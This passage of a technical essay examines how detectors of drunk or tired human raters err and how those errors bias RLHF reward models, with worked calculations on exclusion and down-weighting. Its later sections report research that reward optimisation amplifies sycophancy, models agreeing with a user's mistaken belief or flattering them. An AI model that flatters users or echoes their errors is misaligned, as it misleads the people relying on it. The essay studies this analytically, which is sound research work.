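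Without that validation, a developer who estimated night-time prevalence from flags could be badly wrong. Suppose prevalence stayed at 1.1% day and night, but specificity fell from 82.3% to 77% at night because people were tired. If the developer applied the daytime error rates to both periods, the estimated prevalence of drinking would be nearly seven percentage points higher at night.

AI evaluation offers a real example of this mistake. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. Researchers can correct the resulting scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses the marker's error rates, but those rates may differ between the models being marked. On a set of biology questions, using the marker's error rates on one model's answers to correct two models' scores led to the confident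 conclusion that the worse model was better.

A time-based prior would also treat the same behaviour differently at different times. To have as much influence on the reward model as an office worker at noon, a sober nurse using a chatbot after a Saturday night shift would need to type more like a sober volunteer than the office worker does. That may be correct on average, but it would reduce the influence of people who work or stay awake at night, and their preferences may differ from those of daytime users.

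## What happened when detectors were tried outside the laboratory

A 2021 law directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, to require that new cars detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years, but NHTSA has not yet issued it. One reason, according to the agency's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, is the number of mistakes that even an excellent detector would make.

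### A detector in every car

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. It warns that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including both stopping sober drivers and missing drunk ones.

NHTSA does not show a calculation, but we can make a rough one. If each episode was a single trip, about 0.06% of trips involve an impaired driver. The table assumes that 99.9% accuracy means sensitivity and specificity are both 99.9%.

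| | Impaired trips | Sober trips |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 127 million | 227 million |
| Not flagged | 0.1 million | 226.6 billion |

Only about 36% of the alarms would be true. The 227 million false alarms would also far exceed NHTSA's "tens of millions". Reducing them to 23 million would require a specificity of about 99.99%.

The number of trips is from 2022 and the number of impaired episodes is from 2020. This hardly affects the number of false alarms, because nearly all trips are sober on any estimate, but the share of alarms that are true is much less certain. In the American roadside breath tests, 0.4% of drivers during the day on Friday were at or above the legal limit, about seven times the 0.06% implied here. At a prevalence of 0.4%, 80% of the alarms would be true.

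If 3.8% of an AI developer's feedback came from intoxicated people, as online workers' self-reports suggest, more than 97% of the flags from a 99.9% accurate detector would be correct. But NHTSA knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to that accuracy, and the better of the two classifiers on the Swiss test track flagged 16% of sober driving.

### Drinkers in bars and in daily life

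Nassi, Shams and colleagues (*Virtual Breathalyzer*, 2022) recruited 30 people at three bars that offered unlimited drinks. Each person walked for a few seconds with a phone in a back pocket and a motion-sensing band on one wrist, once before the first drink and again before leaving. The researchers trained models on how each person's walk had changed and counted the models' errors against readings from a breathalyser of the kind police use.

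At a limit equivalent to a blood alcohol level of about 0.05%, the best model identified all nine people who were over it and wrongly flagged one of the other 21. A slightly lower limit moved just one person from the sober group to the drunk group, but the same type of model then missed two of the ten drunk people and wrongly flagged three of the 20 sober ones. At a limit of about 0.08%, it classified everyone as sober, so it missed all three drunk people but was still 90% accurate.

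Breathalysers rarely mislabel people, but even one error matters in a sample this small. If one person just over the limit had blown slightly lower, the number of drunk people would have fallen by a tenth. Labels based on drink counts are much less accurate. Nassi and colleagues describe an earlier project that used phone sensors to sort people by whether they had had up to two drinks, three to six, or more. They object that two drinks make some people drunk and not others. They also mention an attempt to recognise drunk tweets from their wording. This is closer to a developer's problem, but the researchers did not check their results against a breathalyser.

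Sensors that measure alcohol in sweat don't depend on behaviour, so they give some idea of how well a passive detector could do. About 1% of the alcohol a person drinks leaves through the skin. Fairbairn, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A wearable alcohol biosensor*, had 100 regular drinkers wear a wrist sensor for two weeks. They also came to the laboratory for three drinking sessions. In daily life, they used a breathalyser when their phone prompted them, four to six times a day, and every half hour while drinking.

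Across laboratory and field readings combined, the sensor detected alcohol with a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 90.6%. It was much worse at telling how much people had drunk, with an AUC of only 0.738 for recognising an alcohol level of 0.08% or more within drinking episodes.

Alcohol was present in 63% of the breath readings. At a prevalence of 3.8%, the same error rates would make only about 27% of flags correct, even though this device measures alcohol directly and a typing detector would have to infer it. Participants also answered only 69% of the breath-test prompts on average. If they ignored more prompts when drunk, the data would underrepresent some of the most important cases.

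An earlier study of the same brand of sensor, *Examining new-generation transdermal alcohol biosensor performance across laboratory and field contexts* (2022), compared results from 256 people in the laboratory with results from 27 in the field, again using a breathalyser as the ground truth.

| Average error in estimated alcohol level | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 0.007 | 0.019 |
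| Drinking episodes only | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The error was more than twice as large in the field as in the laboratory. During drinking episodes it was about half the American legal limit for driving, so a person at 0.08% could easily appear to be at 0.04%. The average error across all readings was lower, probably because it is easy to estimate zero for someone who hasn't been drinking. Part of the gap between laboratory and field may exist because the model had only a small field sample to learn from. The researchers projected that larger datasets could improve field estimates by more than 25%.

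The right threshold can also change during a study. Newswise's *Wearable alcohol biosensors hold promise for drinking self management* describes a study in which 47 young adults wore this sensor and an older type for up to six days while drinking as usual. The researchers could not find an automatic rule that detected alcohol consistently. The sensor level that corresponded to drinking differed between people who enrolled in the first half of the study and those who enrolled in the second.

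There is still little research on passive detection in daily life. Thornton, Osman and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco*, found 16 studies on measuring alcohol use by phone, and called for more work on objective methods and more checks against a reliable standard. Zhao and Pohl (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Advance Alcohol Research*, reviewed 110 studies that used machine learning to predict drinking, alcohol use disorder and related outcomes. Studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.26). This is a reason to expect an AUC below the 0.98 that Nassi and colleagues obtained from 30 people, although the larger studies may have attempted harder predictions.

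### Tiredness in everyday typing

*Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study of typing and gives the least encouraging result. It analysed 45,042 sessions of ordinary iPhone typing by 366 first-year doctors in the United States over two months. An Apple research tool recorded how fast they typed and how often they deleted, but not what they wrote. Watches recorded when they woke up, and the study used hours awake to measure fatigue.

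The doctors typed fastest about 7.5 hours after waking, when they were 0.098 standard deviations above their own average. By 15.3 hours they were about 0.1 standard deviations below it. If typing speeds roughly follow a bell curve, a session at 15.3 hours would be slower than one at 7.5 hours only about 56% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.56.

Suppose a developer flagged every session that was more than 0.1 standard deviations slower than the person's average. According to Fang and colleagues, over 40% of sessions were that slow even at the hours when people were fastest. The rule would flag about half of sessions at 15.3 hours awake.

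The rate of deletions barely changed with time awake. Neither the length of the previous sleep nor how long the doctors had slept before their training year began had a significant effect on typing speed. These measures would therefore be little help to a developer trying to identify raters who were short of sleep.

Hours awake is an imperfect label, and its errors probably make typing look less informative than it is. A doctor who napped while their watch was charging would count as having been awake since morning. Another might have been awake for 16 hours but just had a strong coffee. Fang and colleagues also could not tell a message to a friend from a work email. Fewer than 4% of sessions came after more than 18 hours awake, so the study provides little evidence about people who have stayed up all night.

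In *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population*, the researchers took a detector they had trained on people woken at night and applied it to the everyday typing of 251 healthy computer users. Average fatigue scores were lower in the morning and around midday, and higher in the afternoon and overnight. A working fatigue detector should produce this pattern, but a change in what people type over the day could also produce it. The field data had no fatigue labels, so the researchers could not calculate the detector's sensitivity or specificity in ordinary use.

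Some researchers have labelled people's typing by the time of day, counting evening typing as tired and morning typing as rested. A detector can score well against these labels by recognising the hour, which a developer could find without a detector.

### Notes by overworked doctors

Unlike the studies above, *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan, 2023) checked whether the people its detector flagged were making worse judgements. It used records of 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department. The researchers trained a model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. The busier doctors' wording was more predictable, and they used fewer words like "think" and "believe" and more like "clear" and "never".

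On notes held back from training, half from each group, the model had an AUC of only 0.60. But its label was workload, and some doctors are well rested after a busy week while others sleep badly after a week off. Random mistakes in the labels pull an AUC towards 0.5. If a is the share of "tired" labels that are wrong and b is the share of "rested" labels that are wrong, then:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

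If 30% of each group's labels were wrong, an AUC of 0.60 for workload would correspond to about 0.75 for actual fatigue. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that their score measures fatigue better than the label they trained it on. As evidence, they report that the score was higher on overnight shifts, after irregular shift times and after a doctor had already seen many patients, although they had not trained the model on any of these factors.

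The formula assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's signal. If the labels and the detector tend to be wrong in the same cases, the measured accuracy will be too high. For example, two sweat sensors may both respond to hand sanitiser, so researchers who used one to check the other would count a shared mistake as a correct detection.

The 0.60 could also be too high because the researchers divided the notes by patient, so the same doctors could appear in both the training and test data. A model could then gain accuracy by recognising the style of doctors who often work long weeks. In later analyses, Hsu and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, and the link with workload remained.

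They then looked at decisions to test patients for a heart attack. A doctor who chooses patients well for these invasive tests should get a higher share of positive results. The share of positive tests was about 18% lower for each standard deviation increase in the fatigue score (19% in the journal version, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue*, 2025). The number of days a doctor had worked made no measurable difference.

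This is the best field evidence that a passive signal can identify worse judgement, and it suggests that a score may do this even if it identifies a person's state poorly. However, the analysis covered only 1,017 cases, and the result was barely statistically significant. The score also depends on the note, and therefore on the patient. A wide-awake doctor might write a generic note about a patient with vague symptoms and order a test that comes back negative. Hsu and colleagues controlled for the patient's main complaint and demographics, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

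A developer could run a similar check by inserting comparisons with known answers and seeing whether people with high impairment scores got more of them wrong. That would test the detector on the outcome that matters for the reward model, without requiring breath tests.

### Police officers and emergency staff

People are not especially good at recognising intoxication either, even when they can see and smell the person. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 50 years of research. In a 1997 study, police officers assessed 9,017 drivers at 156 roadside checkpoints. They failed to detain more than 60% of the drivers whose blood alcohol was above 0.08%, and a quarter of those they did detain on suspicion of drinking were below 0.05%.

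In a 1999 study of 462 injured patients, emergency doctors and nurses missed 23% of the intoxicated patients and judged 26% of the sober ones to be intoxicated. In a 2023 study, emergency staff judged 17% of sober patients to be intoxicated. Accuracy did not consistently improve with experience or seniority.

Some of the better results depend heavily on the mix of people tested. In a study of 4,798 patients in 12 countries, clinicians' ratings agreed with measured alcohol levels 86% of the time, but 82% of the patients were sober. Among patients who said they had been drinking in the previous six hours, agreement fell to 39%. In another study, a standard set of roadside exercises correctly classified 91% of 297 drivers. Other researchers reanalysed the data to account for the many very drunk drivers and estimated accuracy near the legal limit at roughly 30% to 60%.

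Most of this research used blood or breath tests as the ground truth. These tests measure alcohol reliably, but not its effects. In one study of patients with alcohol use disorder, over a fifth of those with an alcohol level above 0.2% showed no visible signs of intoxication. If an observer calls such a person sober, the researchers count a miss, even if the person's judgement is as unimpaired as their speech and balance.

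The table takes field results with both error rates and calculates how many flags would be correct if 3.8% of people were intoxicated.

| Detector | Intoxicated people caught | Sober people flagged | Correct flags at 3.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist sensor, any alcohol (Fairbairn and colleagues) | 89.8% | 9.4% | 27% |
| Walking, limit near 0.05% (Nassi and colleagues) | 9 of 9 | 1 of 21 | 45% |
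| Walking, slightly lower limit (Nassi and colleagues) | 8 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 17% |
| Emergency staff in 1999 (Smith and colleagues) | 77% | 26% | 10% |

These figures are rough because the studies defined intoxication differently, but most flags would be wrong in every row. Human reviewers would be a poor substitute for a breathalyser in labelling data for a new detector, because a detector trained on their opinions would reproduce their mistakes.

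### Sober and rested people who trigger false alarms

The clearest evidence on who is wrongly flagged concerns human observers. In the 1999 hospital study, staff were more likely to think a sober patient was drunk if the patient was young, male or dishevelled. Smith and colleagues add that neurological and psychiatric illnesses can look like intoxication.

The best evidence on software detectors comes from the doctors' notes. Fatigue scores were 12% higher for notes about Black patients and 21% higher for notes about Hispanic patients than for notes about White patients, although the doctors' workloads did not differ by race. Hsu and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention to these patients. If so, the score reflected a real problem other than the number of shifts the doctor had worked. A similar detector could flag a rater because of the subject they were writing about.

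Text written by a language model also scored 74% higher for fatigue than doctors' own writing, presumably because such text is so predictable. A well-rested rater who used a chatbot to polish their comments might therefore get a high fatigue score.

Typing detectors could raise false alarms for people with movement disorders, since researchers already use keystroke timing to look for signs of Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis. The fatigue study used a dataset of everyday typing from more than 800 people, including some who reported these conditions. The researchers ran their detector only on the 251 healthy participants, so its false alarm rate among the others is unknown. They acknowledge that such conditions could mask fatigue or be confused with it.

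The evidence on whether depression slows typing is mixed. Braund, Bal and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into truth*, asked 895 Australian teenagers to type a set text as fast as they could for 30 seconds and complete a depression questionnaire. Symptoms of slowed or restless movement were not associated with typing speed. Appetite problems were associated with slightly faster typing, but this could easily be chance, given how many associations the researchers tested. They also describe earlier studies in which people with more depressive symptoms typed more slowly, and one in which they typed faster. A detector might wrongly flag some depressed people, but these results don't show which ones, or whether they would type unusually slowly or unusually fast.

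Age and language have received too little attention. Fang and colleagues found that age made no significant difference to how typing speed changed with hours awake, but nearly all of their doctors were in their twenties or early thirties. An earlier experiment they cite, by de Jong and colleagues, found that age does change how mental fatigue affects typing.

Fang and colleagues also got similar results when they kept only typing on keyboards set to US English. That is some reassurance about keyboard settings, but not about second-language writers, who may well use a US English keyboard when writing in English. To find out whether these writers trigger more false alarms, researchers would need to record people's first language and compare false alarm rates between first- and second-language writers known to be sober and rested. AI companies that recruit raters in many countries would have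 a good reason to make this comparison.

A new device can change the signal too. Typing on a touchscreen differs enough from typing on a mechanical keyboard that the fatigue detector would need further study before anyone used it on phones. Devices of the same model can also vary. Fairbairn and colleagues used 38 wrist sensors and had to replace five because of odd readings and another 20 because the manufacturer had updated the hardware.

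Comparing people with their own past behaviour would make this problem worse, because a rater who switched from a laptop to a phone would suddenly type differently. A developer could avoid some of these false alarms by recording the device type and starting a new baseline after each change, but the detector would then have no usable baseline for the rater's first sessions on the new device.

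## How detection errors change a learned reward model

A detector's mistakes matter to an AI developer only if they change what the reward model learns. The calculations below continue the earlier example, in which 3.8% of preference comparisons come from intoxicated people and the detector has a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 82.3%. They start with a developer who has no detector and keeps every comparison.

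### Random errors without any correction

Suppose impaired people choose at random, while everyone else follows the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1. If response A is better than B by one unit of reward, unimpaired people pick it 73.1% of the time and impaired people 50% of the time, which gives an overall share of 72.2%. A reward model that reproduces this share learns a gap of 0.96 instead of 1.00.

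Larger gaps shrink more. A true gap of 3 becomes 2.67, and no learned gap can exceed 3.9, because coin flips always give at least 1.9% of the picks to the worse response. The ranking of responses stays the same, though. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the rater has been drinking. They proved that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance that a response wins against the others. Coin flips move every Borda count towards one-half by the same proportion, which preserves their order.

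Reward models can tolerate far more random error than this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model with half its labels random, and it still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses. With entirely random labels, it scored 0.532, close to guessing. Random labels lowered scores most on reasoning and the harder chat questions.

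Random answers reduce precision. If 3.8% of 1,000 comparisons are answered at random, the full set distinguishes two nearly equal responses about as well as 925 comparisons with no random answers. A developer could make up the difference by collecting 8% more comparisons.

### A bias that impaired raters share

More data does not help if impaired people lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through this case for paid raters under psychological strain, and the same algebra applies to drunk ones. Let p₀ be the chance that an unimpaired rater prefers response A, and let δ be the amount by which impairment changes it. If a share f of the judgements come from impaired raters, the average preference is

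(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

In one of their examples, a fifth of the judgements come from affected raters and δ is 0.15, so the average moves by 0.03.

The reward model converts this average into a reward gap. If it fits the data exactly, the gap changes by

Δr = σ⁻¹(p₀ + fδ) − σ⁻¹(p₀)

where σ⁻¹ turns a probability into log-odds. If unimpaired raters are evenly split, their preference for A appears to be 53% instead of 50%, and the reward model gives A an undeserved advantage of 0.12.

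The final stage of training can enlarge that advantage. Let λ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. In the ideal solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun also describe, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ). An error of Δr therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(Δr/λ). With a λ of 1, the odds rise by 13%. With a λ of 0.1, they rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that originally produced the two responses equally often would produce A 77% of the time.

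Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their values illustrative, and so are the values of λ here. If only 3.8% of judgements come from impaired people and δ is still 0.15, the average moves by 0.0057 and the reward gap by 0.023. With a λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.26. A minority this small can rarely reverse a ranking. Even if every impaired person chose B, A would still win as long as at least about 52% of sober people preferred it.

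The last step, from learned reward to behaviour, has better evidence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when responses that show it tend to have higher rewards. They tested this on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

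The researchers then had a language model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the selected response more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less likely to on the others. The bias in these reward models came from ordinary training data, so the test supports the claim that selecting for high reward amplifies an existing bias, but it does not show that impaired raters cause such a bias.

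Their analysis also implies that the effect depends on how often the language model already shows the behaviour. If every flattering response had the undeserved advantage described above and rewards were otherwise equal, multiplying the odds of flattery by 1.26 would raise it from 50% of responses to 56%, or from 1% to about 1.3%.

Raters who share a shift or a queue of disturbing prompts may also be in similar states. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show what this does with a standard formula for clustered data, the Kish design effect:

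effective sample size = N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of raters, each giving one judgement, n is the size of each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same cluster. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 48. The expected shift is still fδ, because correlation does not change the average of the judgements.

Correlation makes the bias harder to find. With 1,000 independent raters who are about evenly split, the standard error of their average preference is 1.6 percentage points, so a developer might just notice a shift of 3 points. With an effective sample of 48, the standard error is 7.2 points. Checking whether raters agree with their colleagues would not reveal the bias if the colleagues are in the same state. Among product users, impairment might cluster by date. A batch of feedback collected on New Year's Eve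 would probably have a much higher f than the yearly average.

### Hard exclusion with even false alarms

The detector flags 206 of every 1,000 comparisons. Deleting them reduces the share made by impaired people from 3.8% to 0.3%.

If impaired people choose at random, exclusion makes the data less useful for separating two nearly equal responses. The remaining comparisons are equivalent to about 789 clean ones, compared with 925 if the developer keeps everything. With this detector, exclusion would improve precision only if more than about 19% of the judgements were random. At the stricter threshold described earlier, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 97.2%, the break-even point is about 4%, so exclusion would make almost no difference at a prevalence of 3.8%.

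Exclusion works much better against a shared bias. With a δ of 0.15, it reduces the shift in the average preference from 0.57 percentage points to 0.04. The loss of data increases random error by about 12%, but that matters less as the dataset grows. If a developer wants to know whether people prefer flattering responses to plain ones, exclusion gives a better estimate (measured by mean squared error) once there are more than about 2,000 comparisons of that kind. Below that number, the added random error outweighs the bias removed.

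### Uneven false alarms

Those figures assume that the sober people whose feedback the developer deletes have the same preferences as the sober people whose feedback it keeps. That may not be true if, for example, the detector flags people with a tremor more often.

Suppose one group gives 20% of the sober feedback, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of that group's comparisons but only 12% of other sober people's. These rates are invented, but they give almost the same overall false alarm rate as before. Excluding the flagged comparisons reduces the group's share of the remaining sober feedback from 20% to 14.6%.

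If the group prefers a response 70% of the time and other sober people prefer it 50% of the time, the correct sober average is 54.0%. Exclusion lowers it to 52.9%, a change about twice as large as the shift that exclusion removes when δ is 0.15. With these false alarm rates, exclusion introduces a larger error than it removes whenever the group's preference differs from other people's by more than about ten percentage points. If the two had the same preferences, uneven false alarms would only make the average less precise.

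A developer who knew which people belonged to the group could restore its share by giving its remaining comparisons more weight. In this example, that would reduce the effective sample size by only about another 2%. But a developer may not know who has a tremor, and the reweighting would work only if the group members the detector did not flag had the same preferences as those it did.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods for filtering out careless annotators. The methods score people by their answers, mostly by how well they agree with others. The paper used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers. One contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed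 with the majority. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average answer drifted away from that of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

Most of the spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The minority who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while some of the filters were better at catching random answers. A detector for drunk raters could make the same mistakes if it looks for disagreement or inconsistency, although drunk raters may not behave like spammers. The detector in this example would delete 20.6% of comparisons, about four times the share at which these filters began to do harm.

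False alarms can also be more common for some comparisons than others. Experiments cited in *ResponseRank* found that people tend to take longer over close choices, so a detector that flags slow answers would delete more of them. If deletion depended only on which pair of responses a person saw, the remaining choices for each pair would keep the right proportions, and the only effect on the reward model would be less precision on close pairs.

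But a pair can be close for one person and easy for another. Suppose 60 of 100 people mildly prefer A and answer slowly, while the other 40 strongly prefer B and answer quickly. Deleting half of the slow answers would leave 30 votes for A and 40 for B, so the reward model would wrongly rank B above A. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a training objective designed to keep small errors in modelling response times from biasing the learned reward, a protection that deleting slow answers does not provide.

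### Three forms of soft down-weighting

A developer who keeps feedback from people suspected of being impaired can reduce its influence in several ways. In the table, Δr is the reward of the response the person picked minus the reward of the other one, and p is the probability that the person was impaired. Training minimizes the quantity in the middle column.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Assumption about a suspected case |
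|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 − p | −(1 − p) log σ(Δr) | The pick deserves less attention |
| Lowered rationality parameter | −log σ(βΔr), with β below 1 | The person follows the reward difference less closely |
| Mixture likelihood | −log[(1 − p)σ(Δr) + p·m] | The pick came from either sober or impaired judgement |

In the mixture likelihood, m is the probability that an impaired person would make the observed choice. If impaired people choose at random between two options, m is 0.5.

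Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an uncommitted annotator in two ways, with a coin-flip mixture and with a lower rationality parameter, β. The two models differ most on easy comparisons. If one response is better by five units, someone who flips a coin half the time picks the worse one about 25% of the time, while someone with a β of 0.5 picks it only 8% of the time. The mixture therefore suits a drunk person who sometimes doesn't read the responses, while a lower β suits one who reads them but judges them less accurately.

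False alarms also affect the methods differently. Lowering a sober person's β changes the reward gap their picks imply, while reducing their weight only makes those picks count for less. Sober people pick the better response 73% of the time when the gap is one unit, but if the developer assumes a β of 0.5 for them, the same 73% implies a gap of two units. In the running example with coin-flip errors, assigning a β of 0.2 to everyone the detector flags would change the learned gap from 0.96 to 1.03. That error is small, but it would grow with the number of false alarms.

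Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for each comparison separately. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy, and the formula

β = σ(k(θ − D))

turns that estimate into a rationality parameter. On the larger of their two datasets, they set θ to 0.40 and k to 30. A choice with a D of 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05. This is soft down-weighting in form, but in practice it is close to hard exclusion.

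They also tested how detector errors affect the weights by comparing the average benefit when the language model judged a pair correctly with the average damage when it judged a pair wrongly. As they added noise to the scores, the detector's accuracy fell from 83% to 57% and the ratio of benefit to damage fell from 1.84 to 1.12, so the weights still did slightly more good than harm. But they did not retrain a model for this test, and their training data usually contained three biased choices for every correct one. When impairment is rare, a detector with the same error rates has many more chances to discount a good judgement than a bad one.

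### A single flag and a graded score

With a yes-or-no flag, prior correction sets p to about 17% for every flagged comparison and about 0.3% for every unflagged one, which gives them weights of 0.83 and almost 1.00. The table compares these weights with the alternatives for the invented group above.

| | Keep everything | Weights of 0.83 and 1.00 | Hard exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size per 1,000 | 1,000 | 995 | 794 |
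| Impaired share of total weight | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Group's share of sober weight | 20% | 19.2% | 14.6% |

Soft weights do almost no harm but have almost no benefit. If impaired people choose at random, soft weights make the 1,000 comparisons as informative as 930 clean ones, up from 925 without weighting. If impaired people share a bias, most of that bias remains in the learned reward model.

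No other weight avoids this trade-off. The detector gives the same flag to 36 impaired comparisons and 170 sober ones, so any weight applies to all of them. A weight of 1 keeps them all, a weight of 0 is hard exclusion, and any weight in between gives an average preference between those two results. In the example, the corrected weights remove about a seventh as much bias as exclusion and introduce about a seventh as much error from uneven false alarms.

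A graded score can do better because it separates strong suspicions from weak ones. The three thresholds in the earlier bell-curve example divide the scores into four bands, and each band can have its own weight. The 13 most suspicious comparisons per 1,000 would be 90% likely to come from impaired people and get a weight of 0.1. The next 41 would get 0.62, the next 152 would get 0.94, and the rest almost 1.00. The impaired share of the total weight would fall to 2.2%, and the effective sample size would be 98% of the full sample. This result depends on the detector being accurate at the extremes, where laboratory data are scarcest.

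Graded weights can also come from the preference data itself. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), a small network learned to weight comparisons using signals such as how far the language model being trained already favoured the chosen response. The network gave correct and randomly reversed labels clearly different weights when 20% or 30% of labels were reversed, but the weights overlapped more at 40%. Such weighting might discount surprising mistakes, whatever the person's state. A consistent bias would be harder to detect, because the language model might learn it too.

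Soft down-weighting loses its benefit and becomes much like hard exclusion if the developer uses laboratory scores without correcting them for prevalence. A detector trained on equal numbers of drunk and sober sessions would give flagged comparisons an 84% probability of impairment, and so a weight of 0.16. The effective sample size would fall to 86%, and the group's share of the sober weight would fall to 15.6%.

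### Modelling impaired choices

The mixture likelihood reduces a person's influence by an amount that depends on which response they pick. Suppose the detector flags someone, so that p is 17%, and m is 0.5. If the person picks the response that the reward model rates three units higher, the probability that they were choosing at random falls to 10%. If they pick the other one, it rises to 69%. Training therefore gives little weight to the surprising pick but still uses the ordinary one.

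Discounting a surprising pick is useful if the pick is a mistake, and harmful if it reflects an unusual but genuine preference, because the reward model would then be discounting people's feedback for disagreeing with it. People whom the detector often flags by mistake would be most exposed to this error.

An accurate model m of impaired people's choices can also remove a shared bias without deleting any feedback. Suppose sober people are evenly split between A and B, while impaired people pick A 65% of the time. If 3.8% of people are impaired, the overall share for A is 50.57%. A developer who knew that rate and modelled impaired people's choices correctly would recover the sober share of 50%, even without a detector. Assuming that impaired people pick A half the time would leave the error almost unchanged, at 0.59 percentage points instead of 0.57. Assuming that they pick A only 35% of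 the time would roughly double it to 1.2 points.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about learning rewards from people's behaviour in general. Treating a systematically irrational person as merely noisy could be worse than learning nothing from them. Modelling the right type of irrationality helped considerably, even when the details were only approximate. For alcohol, the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on the direction of any bias, so there is little basis for choosing m.

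A developer might try to learn m from the data instead. In a simplified simulation, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered two annotators' separate preferences from their pooled comparisons, without a record of who made each one. However, the researchers gave their model the correct form for the annotators' behaviour, and an AI developer would have to guess that form.

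Uneven false alarms could badly distort such an estimate. In the example with the invented group, sober people choose the response 54% of the time. Suppose impaired people choose it 69% of the time. Flagged feedback would then favour the response far more than unflagged feedback, largely because flagged feedback overrepresents the group. A developer who attributed the whole difference to intoxication would estimate that impaired people choose the response 99% of the time. It would be much safer to estimate m by comparing the same people's judgements when drunk and when sober, on a range of prompts.

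### Errors that depend on the topic

Impairment can be common in one topic, such as late-night conversations about a breakup, even when it is rare overall. *CleanRM* (2026) analyses error rates that vary between items. Where the rate is high, the wrong labels dominate training and the reward model memorises them instead of learning the underlying preference.

The bias itself may also vary by topic, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let δ depend on the prompt. They hypothesise that strained raters favour immediate validation and prolonged comfort, mainly on prompts about distress, crisis, loneliness or loss. The strain could carry over from earlier work on disturbing material or build up as raters compare responses to distressing prompts. If it builds up, raters' preferences should drift within a session as the share of such prompts rises.

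Product users often judge replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models favour flattery more than independent rating does, since a person who holds a mistaken belief may prefer the reply that shares it. The bias would favour whatever each user already thinks, so it could reward opposite answers on the same subject. A developer who only checked whether the reward model favoured one side of a debate would miss it.

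Suppose people who have been drinking give 30% of the feedback on distressed late-night conversations, and they pick a comforting response over a practical one 75% of the time, compared with 60% for sober users. The average for this topic is then 64.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points too high. That is about eight times the error in the earlier example, where the prevalence was 3.8%.

The detector may also make more mistakes here, because sober people who are upset might type erratically. Suppose half of the sober users are upset and choose comfort 70% of the time, while the calm half choose it 50% of the time. If the detector flags 60% of the upset sober users and 20% of the calm ones, hard exclusion deletes 56% of the feedback on this topic and lowers the average to 57.4%. That is 2.6 points too low, a smaller error than before and in the opposite direction. Calm people give nearly two-thirds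 of the remaining feedback, so the reward model learns how to answer distressed people mainly from calm ones.

Discounting everything said about a sensitive topic after midnight would not solve this, because a weight based on the hour or topic would leave the proportions of biased and correct feedback within those conversations unchanged. The reward model would also learn less about them. Horter and colleagues tested weights that depended on the question but not on the chosen answer. Biased choices outnumbered correct ones for each question, so reducing all of them equally left the biased majority in place. The final model answered correctly 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% without any weighting. Weights that depended on the chosen answer raised accuracy to 54.6%, although the test set had only 21 questions.

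A single reliability score for each rater has a related weakness. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the same rater may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

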